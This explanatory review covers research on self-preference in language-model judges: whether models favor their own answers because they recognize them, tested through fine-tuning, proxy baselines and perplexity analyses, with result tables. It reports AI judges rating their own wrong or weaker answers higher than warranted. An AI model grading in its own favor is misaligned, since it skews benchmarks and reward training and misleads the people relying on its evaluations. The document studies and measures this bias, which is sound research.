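# Does self-recognition cause self-preference in language-model judges? Tests by fine-tuning and paraphrasing

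## What is claimed, and how self-recognition and self-preference are measured

A judge, or evaluator, is a language model that grades text by picking the better of two answers, scoring a single answer, or ranking several. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). A judge can grade thousands of answers faster and more cheaply than humans can. Often some of the answers come from the judge itself, and judges tend to rate their own answers higher than other graders do. This tendency is called self-preference. One explanation is that the judge recognizes its own writing and favors it for that reason. Researchers have tested this explanation by changing how well a judge can recognize its own text and then measuring its preferences.

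Self-preference in judges can cause problems in both benchmarking and training. In benchmarking, developers run several models on the same tests, and a judge's verdicts decide the ranking. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants on which the judge checks criteria one by one. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges. The margins between leading models can easily be smaller than that. In training, a reward model scores a model's answers, and the training procedure pushes the model toward answers that score well. If the reward model favors text like its own, training pushes the model toward that style, whether or not its answers improve. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback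 loop when a model improves itself using its own verdicts.

Newer models still favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians, then rank all the answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher in the list of eight than the seven other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The physicians' review of the answers was not yet complete, so these numbers measure disagreement among judges and don't show which judge was medically right.

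### The claim, and its two levels

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, NeurIPS 2024) defines self-preference and self-recognition in terms of behavior. Self-preference is when a model favors its own outputs over texts by people or other models. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own outputs from such texts. "Self" here means only that the same underlying model wrote the text and now reads it under a different prompt. The definitions require neither an inner sense of self nor a representation of "me" in the network. Under these definitions, a model can prefer its own text without being able to identify it when asked, and presumably it could also identify its own text and like it less.

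The paper uses "self-preference" somewhat loosely. Its introduction describes a bias, in which the model rates its own text higher than other text that human readers find equally good. The formal definition and the basic score leave out the human readers, so a model that favors its own text because the text is better also counts as self-preferring.

Panickssery and colleagues point out that the hypothesis that self-recognition causes self-preference can mean two things. At the capability level, it means that a judge that is better at recognizing its own text will favor that text more strongly. At the example level, it means that a judge favors a particular answer because it recognized that answer as its own.

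Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, can test the capability-level claim. It produces a second judge with a different level of skill at recognizing its own texts, and the experimenter compares the two judges' average preferences. Editing or paraphrasing an answer can test the example-level claim, because the judge stays the same and only that answer becomes harder to recognize. A result at one level may not hold at the other. Training could make a judge better at recognizing its own texts and also make it prefer them more on average, even if the texts it recognizes are not the ones it favors. The capability-level correlation would then hold, but the example-level claim would be false. Panickssery and colleagues argued for the capability-level claim and left the example-level claim to future work, suggesting paraphrasing as a way to test it.

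### The pairwise measurement, step by step

Their experiments use summaries of 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which both include summaries by human writers. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and the small 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 also summarized the articles. The models wrote one sentence of at most 30 words for each XSUM article and three or four short lines for each CNN/DailyMail article. The researchers cleaned up punctuation, bullet points and stock openings to match the format of the human summaries, because these traces could have revealed who or what wrote a summary.

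In the pairwise format the judge sees an article and two summaries, one of its own and one by another model or a person. It gets one of two prompts:

- The recognition prompt explains that some summaries are the model's own and some are by others, and asks which of the two it wrote.
- The preference prompt asks which of the two it prefers.

Neither prompt reveals who wrote what, and in both cases the judge has to reply with "1" or "2" and nothing else.

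The measurement doesn't stop at the reply. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) before it outputs one. The researchers take the probabilities of "1" and "2", ignore everything else, and rescale the two so that they add up to 1. If the judge's own summary stands first, its confidence in its own text is

c₁ = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2")).

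Then they swap the summaries and ask again. The judge's own text is now number 2, so

c₂ = P("2") / (P("1") + P("2")),

with the new probabilities. The score for the pair is the average, (c₁ + c₂) / 2.

Suppose a judge gets the preference prompt with its own summary in first place, and assigns a probability of 0.72 to "1", 0.18 to "2" and 0.10 to all other tokens. Then c₁ = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. After the swap, it assigns 0.57 to "1" and 0.38 to "2", so c₂ = 0.38 / 0.95 = 0.40. The self-preference score for this pair is the average of c₁ and c₂, 0.60. The judge's top answer is "1" both times, so it votes once for each summary, and the votes alone show no preference. The probabilities show a mild preference for its own summary, which gets a normalized probability of 0.80 in first place, while the rival's gets 0.60 there.

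Running the same pair through the recognition prompt gives a self-recognition score, and averaging each score over all pairs gives the judge's overall scores. A score of 0.5 means the judge leans toward neither member of the pair. A judge that puts all its probability on "1" in both orders has c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, so it scores 0.5.

The swap accounts for the order effect, a change of verdict when the two texts trade places. The effect was large. Averaged over tasks and collections, GPT-4 reversed its verdict in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. On CNN/DailyMail, nearly all of Llama 2's verdicts flipped, so any lean in its scores there reflects small differences in probability, while its actual answer depends on position. As a check, Panickssery and colleagues also counted plain verdicts and set the reversals aside as ambiguous. On XSUM, GPT-4 identified its own summary in both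 orders in 54% of pairs, picked the wrong one in both orders in 15%, and flipped in the remaining 31%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 27%, 15% and 58%.

### The individual format

In the individual format, the judge sees a single summary. For recognition, it answers yes or no to whether it wrote the text. For preference, it rates the summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. To make the result comparable to a pairwise score, they divide the judge's value for its own summary by the sum of its values for that summary and a rival summary of the same article. For example, ratings of 4 for its own summary and 3 for the rival give 4/7, or about 0.57.

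This is a harder test of recognition because the judge has nothing to compare the text with, and all scores fell. Only GPT-4 could still distinguish much between authors. The raw answers were also badly skewed. GPT-4's confidence in "yes" stayed below 0.2 for texts from every source, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer "yes" for nearly every text.

### What the untrained models scored in 2024

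Without any training for the task, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the other two models and of human writers with 73.5% accuracy. The pairwise scores in the table below don't exactly match this figure because they are average confidences, not the share of correct answers.

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Preference, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
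| Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

Panickssery and colleagues report that all three models disproportionately favor their own summaries and recognize them better than chance. The table supports this well for GPT-4 but poorly for the other two. Llama 2's scores are all within about 0.01 of 0.5, and GPT-3.5 scores below 0.5 on both measures for CNN/DailyMail, where it slightly favored other summaries over its own. The paper gives no significance tests for these scores.

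Self-recognition also varied with the source of the other summary, which the averages don't show. All three judges most easily distinguished their own summaries from human-written ones, and Llama 2 could effectively distinguish its summaries only from those. GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its summaries from GPT-4's. The researchers were surprised that GPT-4 found it no easier to tell its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, since one would expect summaries by Llama 2, the weaker model, to be easier to distinguish.

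These models are now old, and later work suggests caution about treating any single recognition score as a fixed trait of a model. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 newer models in both formats, using texts from four kinds of task. Pairwise questions gave a higher median accuracy than individual ones, and a wider spread. Accuracy also depended on the kind of text and on whether the candidate answer appeared inside the user's message or as an earlier reply by the model. They think these differences explain much of the disagreement between previous studies, some of which reported robust recognition and others hardly any. They also found that models tend to identify texts as their own when they judge them to be good, which is one of the rival explanations for the link between recognition and preference.

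### When a judge is right to favor itself

A judge can score 0.7 on self-preference without being biased if its summaries really are better 70% of the time. To measure quality independently, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators with humanities degrees to compare 300 pairs of summaries by the three models, with three votes per pair. The annotators preferred GPT-3.5 over Llama 2 in 58% of judgments, GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 in 57%, and GPT-4 over Llama 2 in 63%. GPT-4's self-preference scores of 0.705 and 0.912 are well above both of its rates, and the researchers conclude that its self-preference is out of proportion to the difference in quality.

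This is probably correct, but the comparison is rough. GPT-4's overall scores include comparisons with human-written summaries, where every judge showed the most self-preference, but the annotators never rated those summaries. Human votes are also noisy. If annotators often can't decide and pick more or less at random, their win rates move toward 50% even when one summary is consistently a bit better, and a more consistent judge would then look biased by comparison.

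Self-preference can also be detected without human raters. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair written by each model. If they agreed about quality, the scores they gave their own summaries would add up to 1, since one model's win is the other's loss. For pairs of models in the study, the sum was above 1. So on at least some articles, each model preferred its own summary, and they can't both be right. This doesn't show which model is wrong, or on which articles.

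Ansari and colleagues show that counting how often a judge ranks its own answers above others can be a very misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the panel as a whole also put Opus first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competition, but it still placed them higher than the other judges did.

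With summaries or medical advice there is no answer key, so the dispute about quality never quite ends. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, moved the question to tasks that have one: math problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs that either pass their tests or fail. This allows a cleaner distinction. Legitimate self-preference is when the judge chooses its own answer and that answer is objectively the better one. Harmful self-preference is when it chooses its own answer although the other one is objectively better. To measure them, the researchers keep only the items where exactly one of the two answers is correct. They run each comparison in both orders, and count a tie if the two runs pick different winners. Then they compute two fractions, each averaged over the rival models:

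- The legitimate self-preference ratio takes all cases where the judge chose its own answer, and gives the share where that answer was correct.
- The harmful self-preference propensity takes all cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other right, and gives the share where it chose its own anyway.

Because the denominators differ, both numbers can be high at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strong model is right on 180 of 200 such items and its rival is right on the other 20. As judge, the model chooses its own answer on 175 of the 180 and on 16 of the 20. Then 175 of its 191 choices in its own favor were correct, a legitimate ratio of 92%, and its harmful propensity is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Real models show the same pattern; on 500 math problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model had a legitimate ratio of about 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Chen and colleagues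 found that most of the self-preference of strong models is legitimate, but that strong models are also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer when it is wrong.

"Harmful" describes the outcome without specifying its cause. A model that accepted faulty reasoning while writing its own answer might accept the same reasoning again while judging, whoever wrote the answer. Some judges are also lenient with all models. Pombal and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate at which a judge overrates its own answers by the rate at which it overrates those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

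### Why a correlation does not settle the cause

In the 2024 table, higher self-recognition scores tend to accompany higher self-preference scores. GPT-4 is highest on both, while GPT-3.5 is above 0.5 on both for one collection and below 0.5 on both for the other. Three models are limited evidence, but the two measures are also correlated within individual judges. Panickssery and colleagues computed, over pairs of summaries, the correlation between a judge's confidence that a summary is its own and its confidence that the same summary is better. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two quantities rank the cases identically and around 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning had a τ of 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 had 0.73 and 0.50.

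The Llama 2 figures are strange if the correlation is a sign that recognition causes preference. Llama 2 could barely recognize its own text, scoring 0.514 on XSUM, yet its answers to the two questions were more strongly correlated than GPT-3.5's. Accurate recognition can hardly explain this correlation. Llama 2 may favor whatever text it takes for its own, rightly or wrongly, or it may answer both questions from one overall impression of the text. The correlation would also fit a judge that claims to have written texts because they are good, or one that responds to familiar wording in both tasks.

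An experimenter can separate these possibilities by changing recognition, trying to keep everything else the same, and measuring preference again. If recognition drives preference, preference should move in the same direction. If both depend on quality or familiarity, changing recognition alone should not change preference. Panickssery and colleagues used fine-tuning to change recognition, but wrote that truly validating the causal claim would need tools that did not yet exist for examining a model's internal mechanism.

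It is hard to change a judge's self-recognition without changing anything else. Fine-tuning a judge on authorship questions may change how it answers any question about two texts, for instance by making it more confident in general. For this reason the researchers also trained judges on control tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the longer of two summaries. Editing can also change more than recognition. If an experimenter rewords a judge's answer until the judge no longer recognizes it, the new wording may be a little clumsier, and the judge may like it less for that reason.

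## Why recognition and preference can go together without one causing the other

Recognition and preference could be linked for at least three reasons other than recognition causing preference. The judge may claim as its own whichever text it finds better. It may pick its own wrong answers because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones on hard questions, in which case it would make the same mistakes when judging another model's answers. Or it may favor text that it finds predictable, as its own text usually is.

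### Perceived quality

St. Amand and colleagues measured both recognition and preference in most of their 21 models. The models first answered 250 prompts, which covered summaries of how-to articles, open-ended chat, questions on sensitive topics, and programming tasks. In the pairwise tests, the judge had to pick its own original output to measure recognition, and the higher-quality answer to measure preference. The instructions for the two tests were otherwise nearly identical.

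For each judge and each kind of text, the researchers counted how often the judge identified its own answer and how often it rated its own answer higher. Across the 18 models that were asked both questions, one rate predicted the other well. R², the share of the variation in one rate that a straight-line fit on the other explains, was between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of text. When judges saw one answer at a time, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. Part of that drop probably occurs because scores in this format stay close to chance, which leaves little variation to explain.

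A correlation like this is consistent with causation in either direction. Comparing strong and weak models is more informative. The researchers used each model's Elo score from Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers. On average, a judge's accuracy at picking its own answer from a pair rose by 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which it led the other model. The fitted line puts accuracy at 60% when the two models have equal scores, 75% when the judge leads by 100 points, and 45%, which is worse than guessing, when it trails by 100.

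Recognition can't explain results below chance. A judge that can't recognize its own text would score around 50%. To score lower, it has to respond to a real difference between the texts but misidentify who wrote which. A judge that claims the better text as its own will make this mistake whenever its rival is stronger. St. Amand and colleagues call this tendency to claim the better text the quality heuristic. At least part of the correlation between recognition and preference therefore comes from perceived quality influencing the answer about authorship.

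The tendency to claim the better text as one's own makes strong models look better at recognizing themselves than they are. Across all pairs, the correlation between a judge's own Elo score and its pairwise accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.80 for the four kinds of text. When the researchers kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other, it fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. The 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues may have the same problem, since GPT-4, which scored highest on both self-recognition and self-preference, was also the strongest of their three models. The same tendency could also explain why GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own summaries from GPT-4's.

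But quality doesn't seem to fully explain a judge's accuracy. The gap in Elo accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in it. At equal Elo, fitted accuracy in the pairwise format is above 50% for 21 of 23 judges, and for 17 of them the 95% interval lies entirely above 50%. (Some models count twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.) Fitted accuracy is 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for Claude Opus 4.1, but only 53% for GPT-4.1 and 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

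Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest Elo score in the study, and on several kinds of text it identified its own answers significantly less often than chance. Yet the fitted line puts its accuracy at 64% against a model of equal Elo. It may have some ability to recognize its own text, hidden by its tendency to claim the better answer as its own. Or the 64% may be an artifact, since no other rated model was within 80 Elo points of it, so the estimate extends the line well beyond the data.

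Comparing models at equal Elo also doesn't fully control for quality, because two models with the same overall rating can differ a lot on a given prompt. The researchers didn't control for length or correctness. Few pairs are within 20 Elo points, and many of those come from a single developer. Most judges do better than Elo alone predicts, but some of the surplus may still come from quality differences that Elo doesn't capture.

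This helps explain why studies disagree about whether models can recognize themselves. In St. Amand and colleagues' review of earlier work, the positive results come mostly from pairwise tests, often with human-written text as the alternative. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answers, sometimes from multiple-choice lineups of several models' answers. The models mostly chose the answer they rated best. A strong model that does this will score better than a weak one, even if neither recognizes its own answers. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues showed ten leading models one text at a time. The models attributed texts to well-known model families far too often, regardless of who had written them.

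The test format also affects how much recognition is measured. With single texts, St. Amand and colleagues gave equal weight to a judge's own texts and to those of others, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. Qwen 3.0 80B ranked third of all judges on pairs but twelfth on single texts, so researchers testing Qwen could report strong recognition if they used pairs and almost none if they used single texts.

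If perceived quality drives both recognition and preference, self-preference should mostly disappear when the two texts are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on such pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every model's answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders. As a baseline, they subtracted how often the same judge chose an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair.

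Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored the other model's, and three scored close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, so it rated its own answers lower than GPT-5 and Gemini did. Llama 3.2 3B scored zero because it almost never gave the same verdict when the two answers were swapped, so a score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair.

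These results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency of models to favor what they recognize, but they don't show that recognition causes the eight positive cases. "Equal" means equal according to two models whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. Subtracting the baseline corrects for order effects and indecision but not for the judge's taste, because the designated answer in the baseline is arbitrary. A judge that both likes and writes long, heavily formatted answers would still appear to prefer its own.

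### Ordinary judging errors

Chen and colleagues measure harmful self-preference only on questions that the judge itself got wrong. A model that can't solve a problem is probably also bad at grading answers to it, and a bad grader will often pick its own wrong answer even if it has no bias toward itself.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measure how much of harmful self-preference is error of this kind. They take a question x on which the judge J was wrong and a rival R was right, and look for another model K that was also wrong. K's answer is the proxy. The judge compares its own answer with R's, and then, separately, K's answer with R's. Write s(A, B) for the probability that the judge gives to answer A over answer B, averaged over both orders. The difference for one question is

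Δ(x) = s(own answer, R's answer) − s(K's answer, R's answer).

Both terms of Δ(x) use the same judge, question and right answer. Only the wrong answer changes, and in the second term another model wrote it. If several other models got the question wrong, the researchers average the second term over those models. The mean of Δ(x) over all N such questions is the self-preference that ordinary error doesn't explain. Dividing this mean by its standard error, √(Var(Δ)/N), gives a t statistic for testing whether the mean is above zero.

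On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long reading passages, Llama-4-Scout judged 2,146 comparisons in which its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. It gave its own answer an average probability of 35.3%. When a proxy replaced its own answer, it gave the proxy an average of 28.8%. About 82% of the apparent self-preference was therefore Llama-4-Scout's ordinary tendency to choose wrong answers. The remaining 6.5 points are clearly distinguishable from zero with this many comparisons.

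The table gives this case and some others from the same paper. The proxy column follows from the two figures that the researchers report.

| Judge and task | Own worse answer | Proxy answer | Remainder | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 | 2,146 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 | 2,259 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
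| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 | 114 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 | 173 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |

On QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B favored other models' wrong answers more often than their own wrong answers. The older measure would have counted both as self-preferring about a third of the time. Large models often still show sizable self-preference under the newer measure, as on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

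Over 16 models and nine datasets, the proxy baseline accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and only about half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant. The 89.6% matches a plain average of the percentage reductions for all judges and tasks except the news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the remaining self-preference is negative. Capping each at 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which leaves the conclusion much the same. The share still varies between judges, and for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, the baseline removes only 64%.

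The news summaries matter most for the original claim, because the judges and the two collections come from the 2024 paper. With GPT-5 deciding which summary was better, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries a probability of about 48%, and other models' worse summaries nearly 70%. This gap may reflect the quality of the summaries rather than a bias by GPT-4 against itself. The other models' summaries, used as proxies for GPT-4's, came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4 and quite possibly better at summarizing. The label "worse than the rival" doesn't record how much worse. If the proxies lost narrowly and GPT-4's summaries lost clearly, GPT-4 was right to rate the proxies higher. The news results are therefore weaker evidence than the results on tasks with an answer key, but they still remove some of the support for the 2024 claim.

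The subtraction could also be too large if a judge favors the models most closely related to it as well as itself. A proxy from the same family would then benefit from some of the same bias, so the subtraction would remove some real self-preference. Such family effects seem to exist. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested judges that never scored their own output and found a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points for the judge's own family, as Żatuchin notes in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

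Roytburg and colleagues reran their analysis without proxies from the judge's family, and the results barely changed, so related proxies can't explain most of the drop. They also checked whether the proxies were about as capable as the judges they stood in for. A judge's win rate against its rivals correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of its proxies, and the two rates were nearly equal.

The subtraction may also be too small. A judge that chose option B when it answered a question may choose B again when it judges, whoever argues for it, and many proxies argue for a different wrong option. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on math, multiple-choice and coding tasks, using only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over these tasks, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B still favored their own version by 8 to 13 points, so agreement with the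 answer can't fully explain their preference. When the researchers instead kept only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy, the same three models had remainders of 2 to 8 points. For four of the eleven judges, the sign of the remainder changed under at least one of these alternatives, so a remainder of a few points in either direction is weak evidence.

Another result supports the view that difficulty causes most of the errors. The researchers measured how undecided each judge was, from nearly certain to evenly split, on questions it had failed. Judges that were undecided about their own answers were about equally undecided about the proxies. Removing the judge's own text from the comparison changed which answer it favored but hardly changed its overall confidence.

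Letting the judge reason before its verdict doesn't reliably remove the remainder. Chen and colleagues found that such reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but the results vary by judge and task when measured against the proxy baseline. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's remainder on MMLU fell from 10.3 points to −4.8, while Qwen2.5-14B's remainder on math problems rose from −2.8 to 18.4.

The proxy baseline shows that some judges, mostly large ones, respond to something in their own text that is missing from other models' equally wrong answers, but it can't show what that is. The judge may recognize the text or find it easier to predict.

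### Familiarity

The probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens also show how predictable a text is to it. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

where N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, since the model built the text by picking tokens that it considered likely.

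In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared judges' ratings with those of human evaluators. The judges rated low-perplexity text higher than the humans did, whether or not the judges had written it. The researchers conclude that perplexity underlies the bias, and that judges favor their own text because it is familiar. On this view, a judge could favor its own text without recognizing it, and would favor another writer's text just as much if it were equally predictable.

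This would explain why Llama 2's answers about authorship and quality were closely correlated in the 2024 experiments, even though it could barely identify its own summaries. Both answers could depend on how predictable a summary was. But a correlation with perplexity, like one with recognition, doesn't prove causation. Predictable text is often also conventional and smoothly written, and judges may have learned to rate such prose higher than people do. Low perplexity would then accompany high ratings without causing them.

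There is good evidence that models process their own text differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is the spread of a model's predictions for the next token: H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible tokens. Perplexity, by contrast, measures how well the model predicted the text it has read. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no such difference on the same texts.

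The effect also grows with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). In models with about 70 billion, entropy on the model's own text was lower by 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units based on natural logarithms). For comparison, Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Artificially raising this signal made the model's next-token predictions less certain, and lowering it made them more certain.

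The growth with size fits the proxy results, where large models tended to keep the largest remainders, but it would also fit recognition or anything else that improves with size. G. and Lindsey also didn't ask their models to judge anything. The gap was widest when the text appeared as the model's own reply, whereas a judge usually reads candidate answers inside a user's message. Llama-3.1-70B still showed a gap when the text was in a user's message, though a smaller one.

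If familiarity of this kind produced a strong preference, models should favor their own text even over text by other models. Żatuchin looked for this in data that Laurito, Davis and colleagues had published in 2025. They had five models describe products, scientific papers and films, and then had the same five choose between a model's description and a human's. This gives a table for each collection, with five writers down the side and five judges across the top. Żatuchin splits each cell into parts:

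share choosing writer i's text = average + appeal of writer i + judge j's liking for model text + γ (only if i = j).

The last term, γ, is the own-model premium, which is what remains after accounting for writers that every judge favors and judges that favor all model-written text. In a complete table, it equals the average of the five cells where a model judges its own text minus the average of the other twenty.

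For products, the two averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 points for films. Over all three collections, it was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for which writer in all 120 possible ways, and 14% of these assignments gave a premium at least as large. All five judges shared a much stronger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

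The analysis would have detected a premium of 5 points with 97% probability, but it would probably have missed one below about 3. All five models date from before 2025. In every comparison the alternative was a human-written text, so no judge had to choose between its own text and another model's. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the counts are public, so anyone can recompute the result.

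Two of the five models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were also in G. and Lindsey's study, where each had lower entropy on its own text. So a model can process its own text with more confidence, but this may add little or nothing to its preference for that text. A small test on tasks with an automatic checker is consistent with this. Żatuchin reports that Guey and Bougault (2026) found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families, though they couldn't rule out effects under 13 points.

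Żatuchin also ran the analysis on an older dataset from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in which four models answered questions using two passages, one from a search and one written by a model. The result was very different, with an own-model premium of 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes about a question restates what the model would have answered anyway, so the model may prefer the passage only because the content matches its own answer. The proxies with matching wrong answers were meant to solve this same problem.

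If a judge recognizes its own text because the text is easy to predict, then familiarity is how recognition works rather than a competing explanation. That would still leave open whether recognition causes preference. The judge might favor the text because it identifies the text as its own, or predictability might separately raise both its preference and its claim of authorship. Changing which author the judge attributes the text to, while keeping the wording the same, should change its preference only in the first case.

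Some evidence suggests that claims of authorship don't depend much on predictability. G. and Lindsey cite earlier work by Ackerman and Panickssery, who found that perplexity poorly predicted which texts Llama 3 8B claimed to have written. In their own experiment, G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply for it with words about haggis. When asked afterward, the model usually reported, correctly, that someone else had begun its reply. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the question with one taken from a question specifically about haggis, and the model mostly stopped reporting the interference. Inserting only the part of this change that carried information about surprise and entropy did not alter the model's report, while inserting only the rest produced the full effect.

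So in this experiment, the model's explicit report didn't use the surprise signal that lowers its entropy on its own text. The model seems to have compared the reply with a plan it had formed while reading the question. A judge reading an answer from an earlier conversation has no such plan, so it must identify its own text in some other way, and predictability may still help.

This ambiguity affects how much each intervention can show. Replacing a few words with synonyms makes an answer harder to recognize, but it probably also makes the answer less predictable to the judge, so a drop in preference would fit both explanations. An author label changes the apparent author but not the answer's wording. Training a judge to identify another model's text as its own may also make that text more familiar to the judge.

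## Fine-tuning a judge to recognize its own text

To change how well a judge recognizes its own text, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on that task, then measured which summaries the trained judges preferred. GPT-3.5 preferred its own summaries much more strongly after training. The results for Llama 2 are harder to interpret, and even for GPT-3.5 it isn't clear that recognition was the reason.

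### The training procedure

The researchers took 1,000 articles from each of the two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and used 500 from each for training and the other 500 for testing. Each training example consists of an article and two summaries, one by the judge and one by either the human writer or one of the other two models. The researchers use the same recognition prompt for training and testing, and the correct reply is the number of the judge's own summary.

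Training changes the model's parameters so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

loss = −ln P(correct digit).

A judge that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The judge learns to predict only the final digit, so it gets no practice in writing or explaining. No training example concerns quality, so any change in the judge's preferences is a side effect of learning to answer a question about authorship.

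The researchers ran this training with 2, 10 and 500 examples. They trained each judge on one collection and tested it on both to see whether the effect carried over. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service. For Llama 2, they used their own code, stored the parameters at reduced precision (8 bits each), and went through the data once. They also trained five versions of each model per collection on control tasks, for a total of 16 fine-tuned versions per model.

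### What happened to the scores

The table gives each judge's recognition score, then its preference score, on the test articles. A score of 0.5 means the judge leans neither way. The τ columns give Kendall's τ between the judge's confidence that a summary is its own and its confidence that the same summary is better.

| Judge and training | XSUM: recognition / preference | τ | CNN/DailyMail: recognition / preference | τ |
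|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 0.535 / 0.582 | 0.41 | 0.481 / 0.431 | 0.37 |
| 2 examples, XSUM | 0.631 / 0.618 | 0.69 | 0.453 / 0.376 | 0.64 |
| 10 examples, XSUM | 0.674 / 0.657 | 0.66 | 0.489 / 0.421 | 0.59 |
| 500 examples, XSUM | 0.896 / 0.898 | 0.74 | 0.738 / 0.750 | 0.82 |
| 2 examples, CNN/DailyMail | 0.620 / 0.587 | 0.44 | 0.497 / 0.423 | 0.39 |
| 10 examples, CNN/DailyMail | 0.649 / 0.627 | 0.57 | 0.587 / 0.487 | 0.48 |
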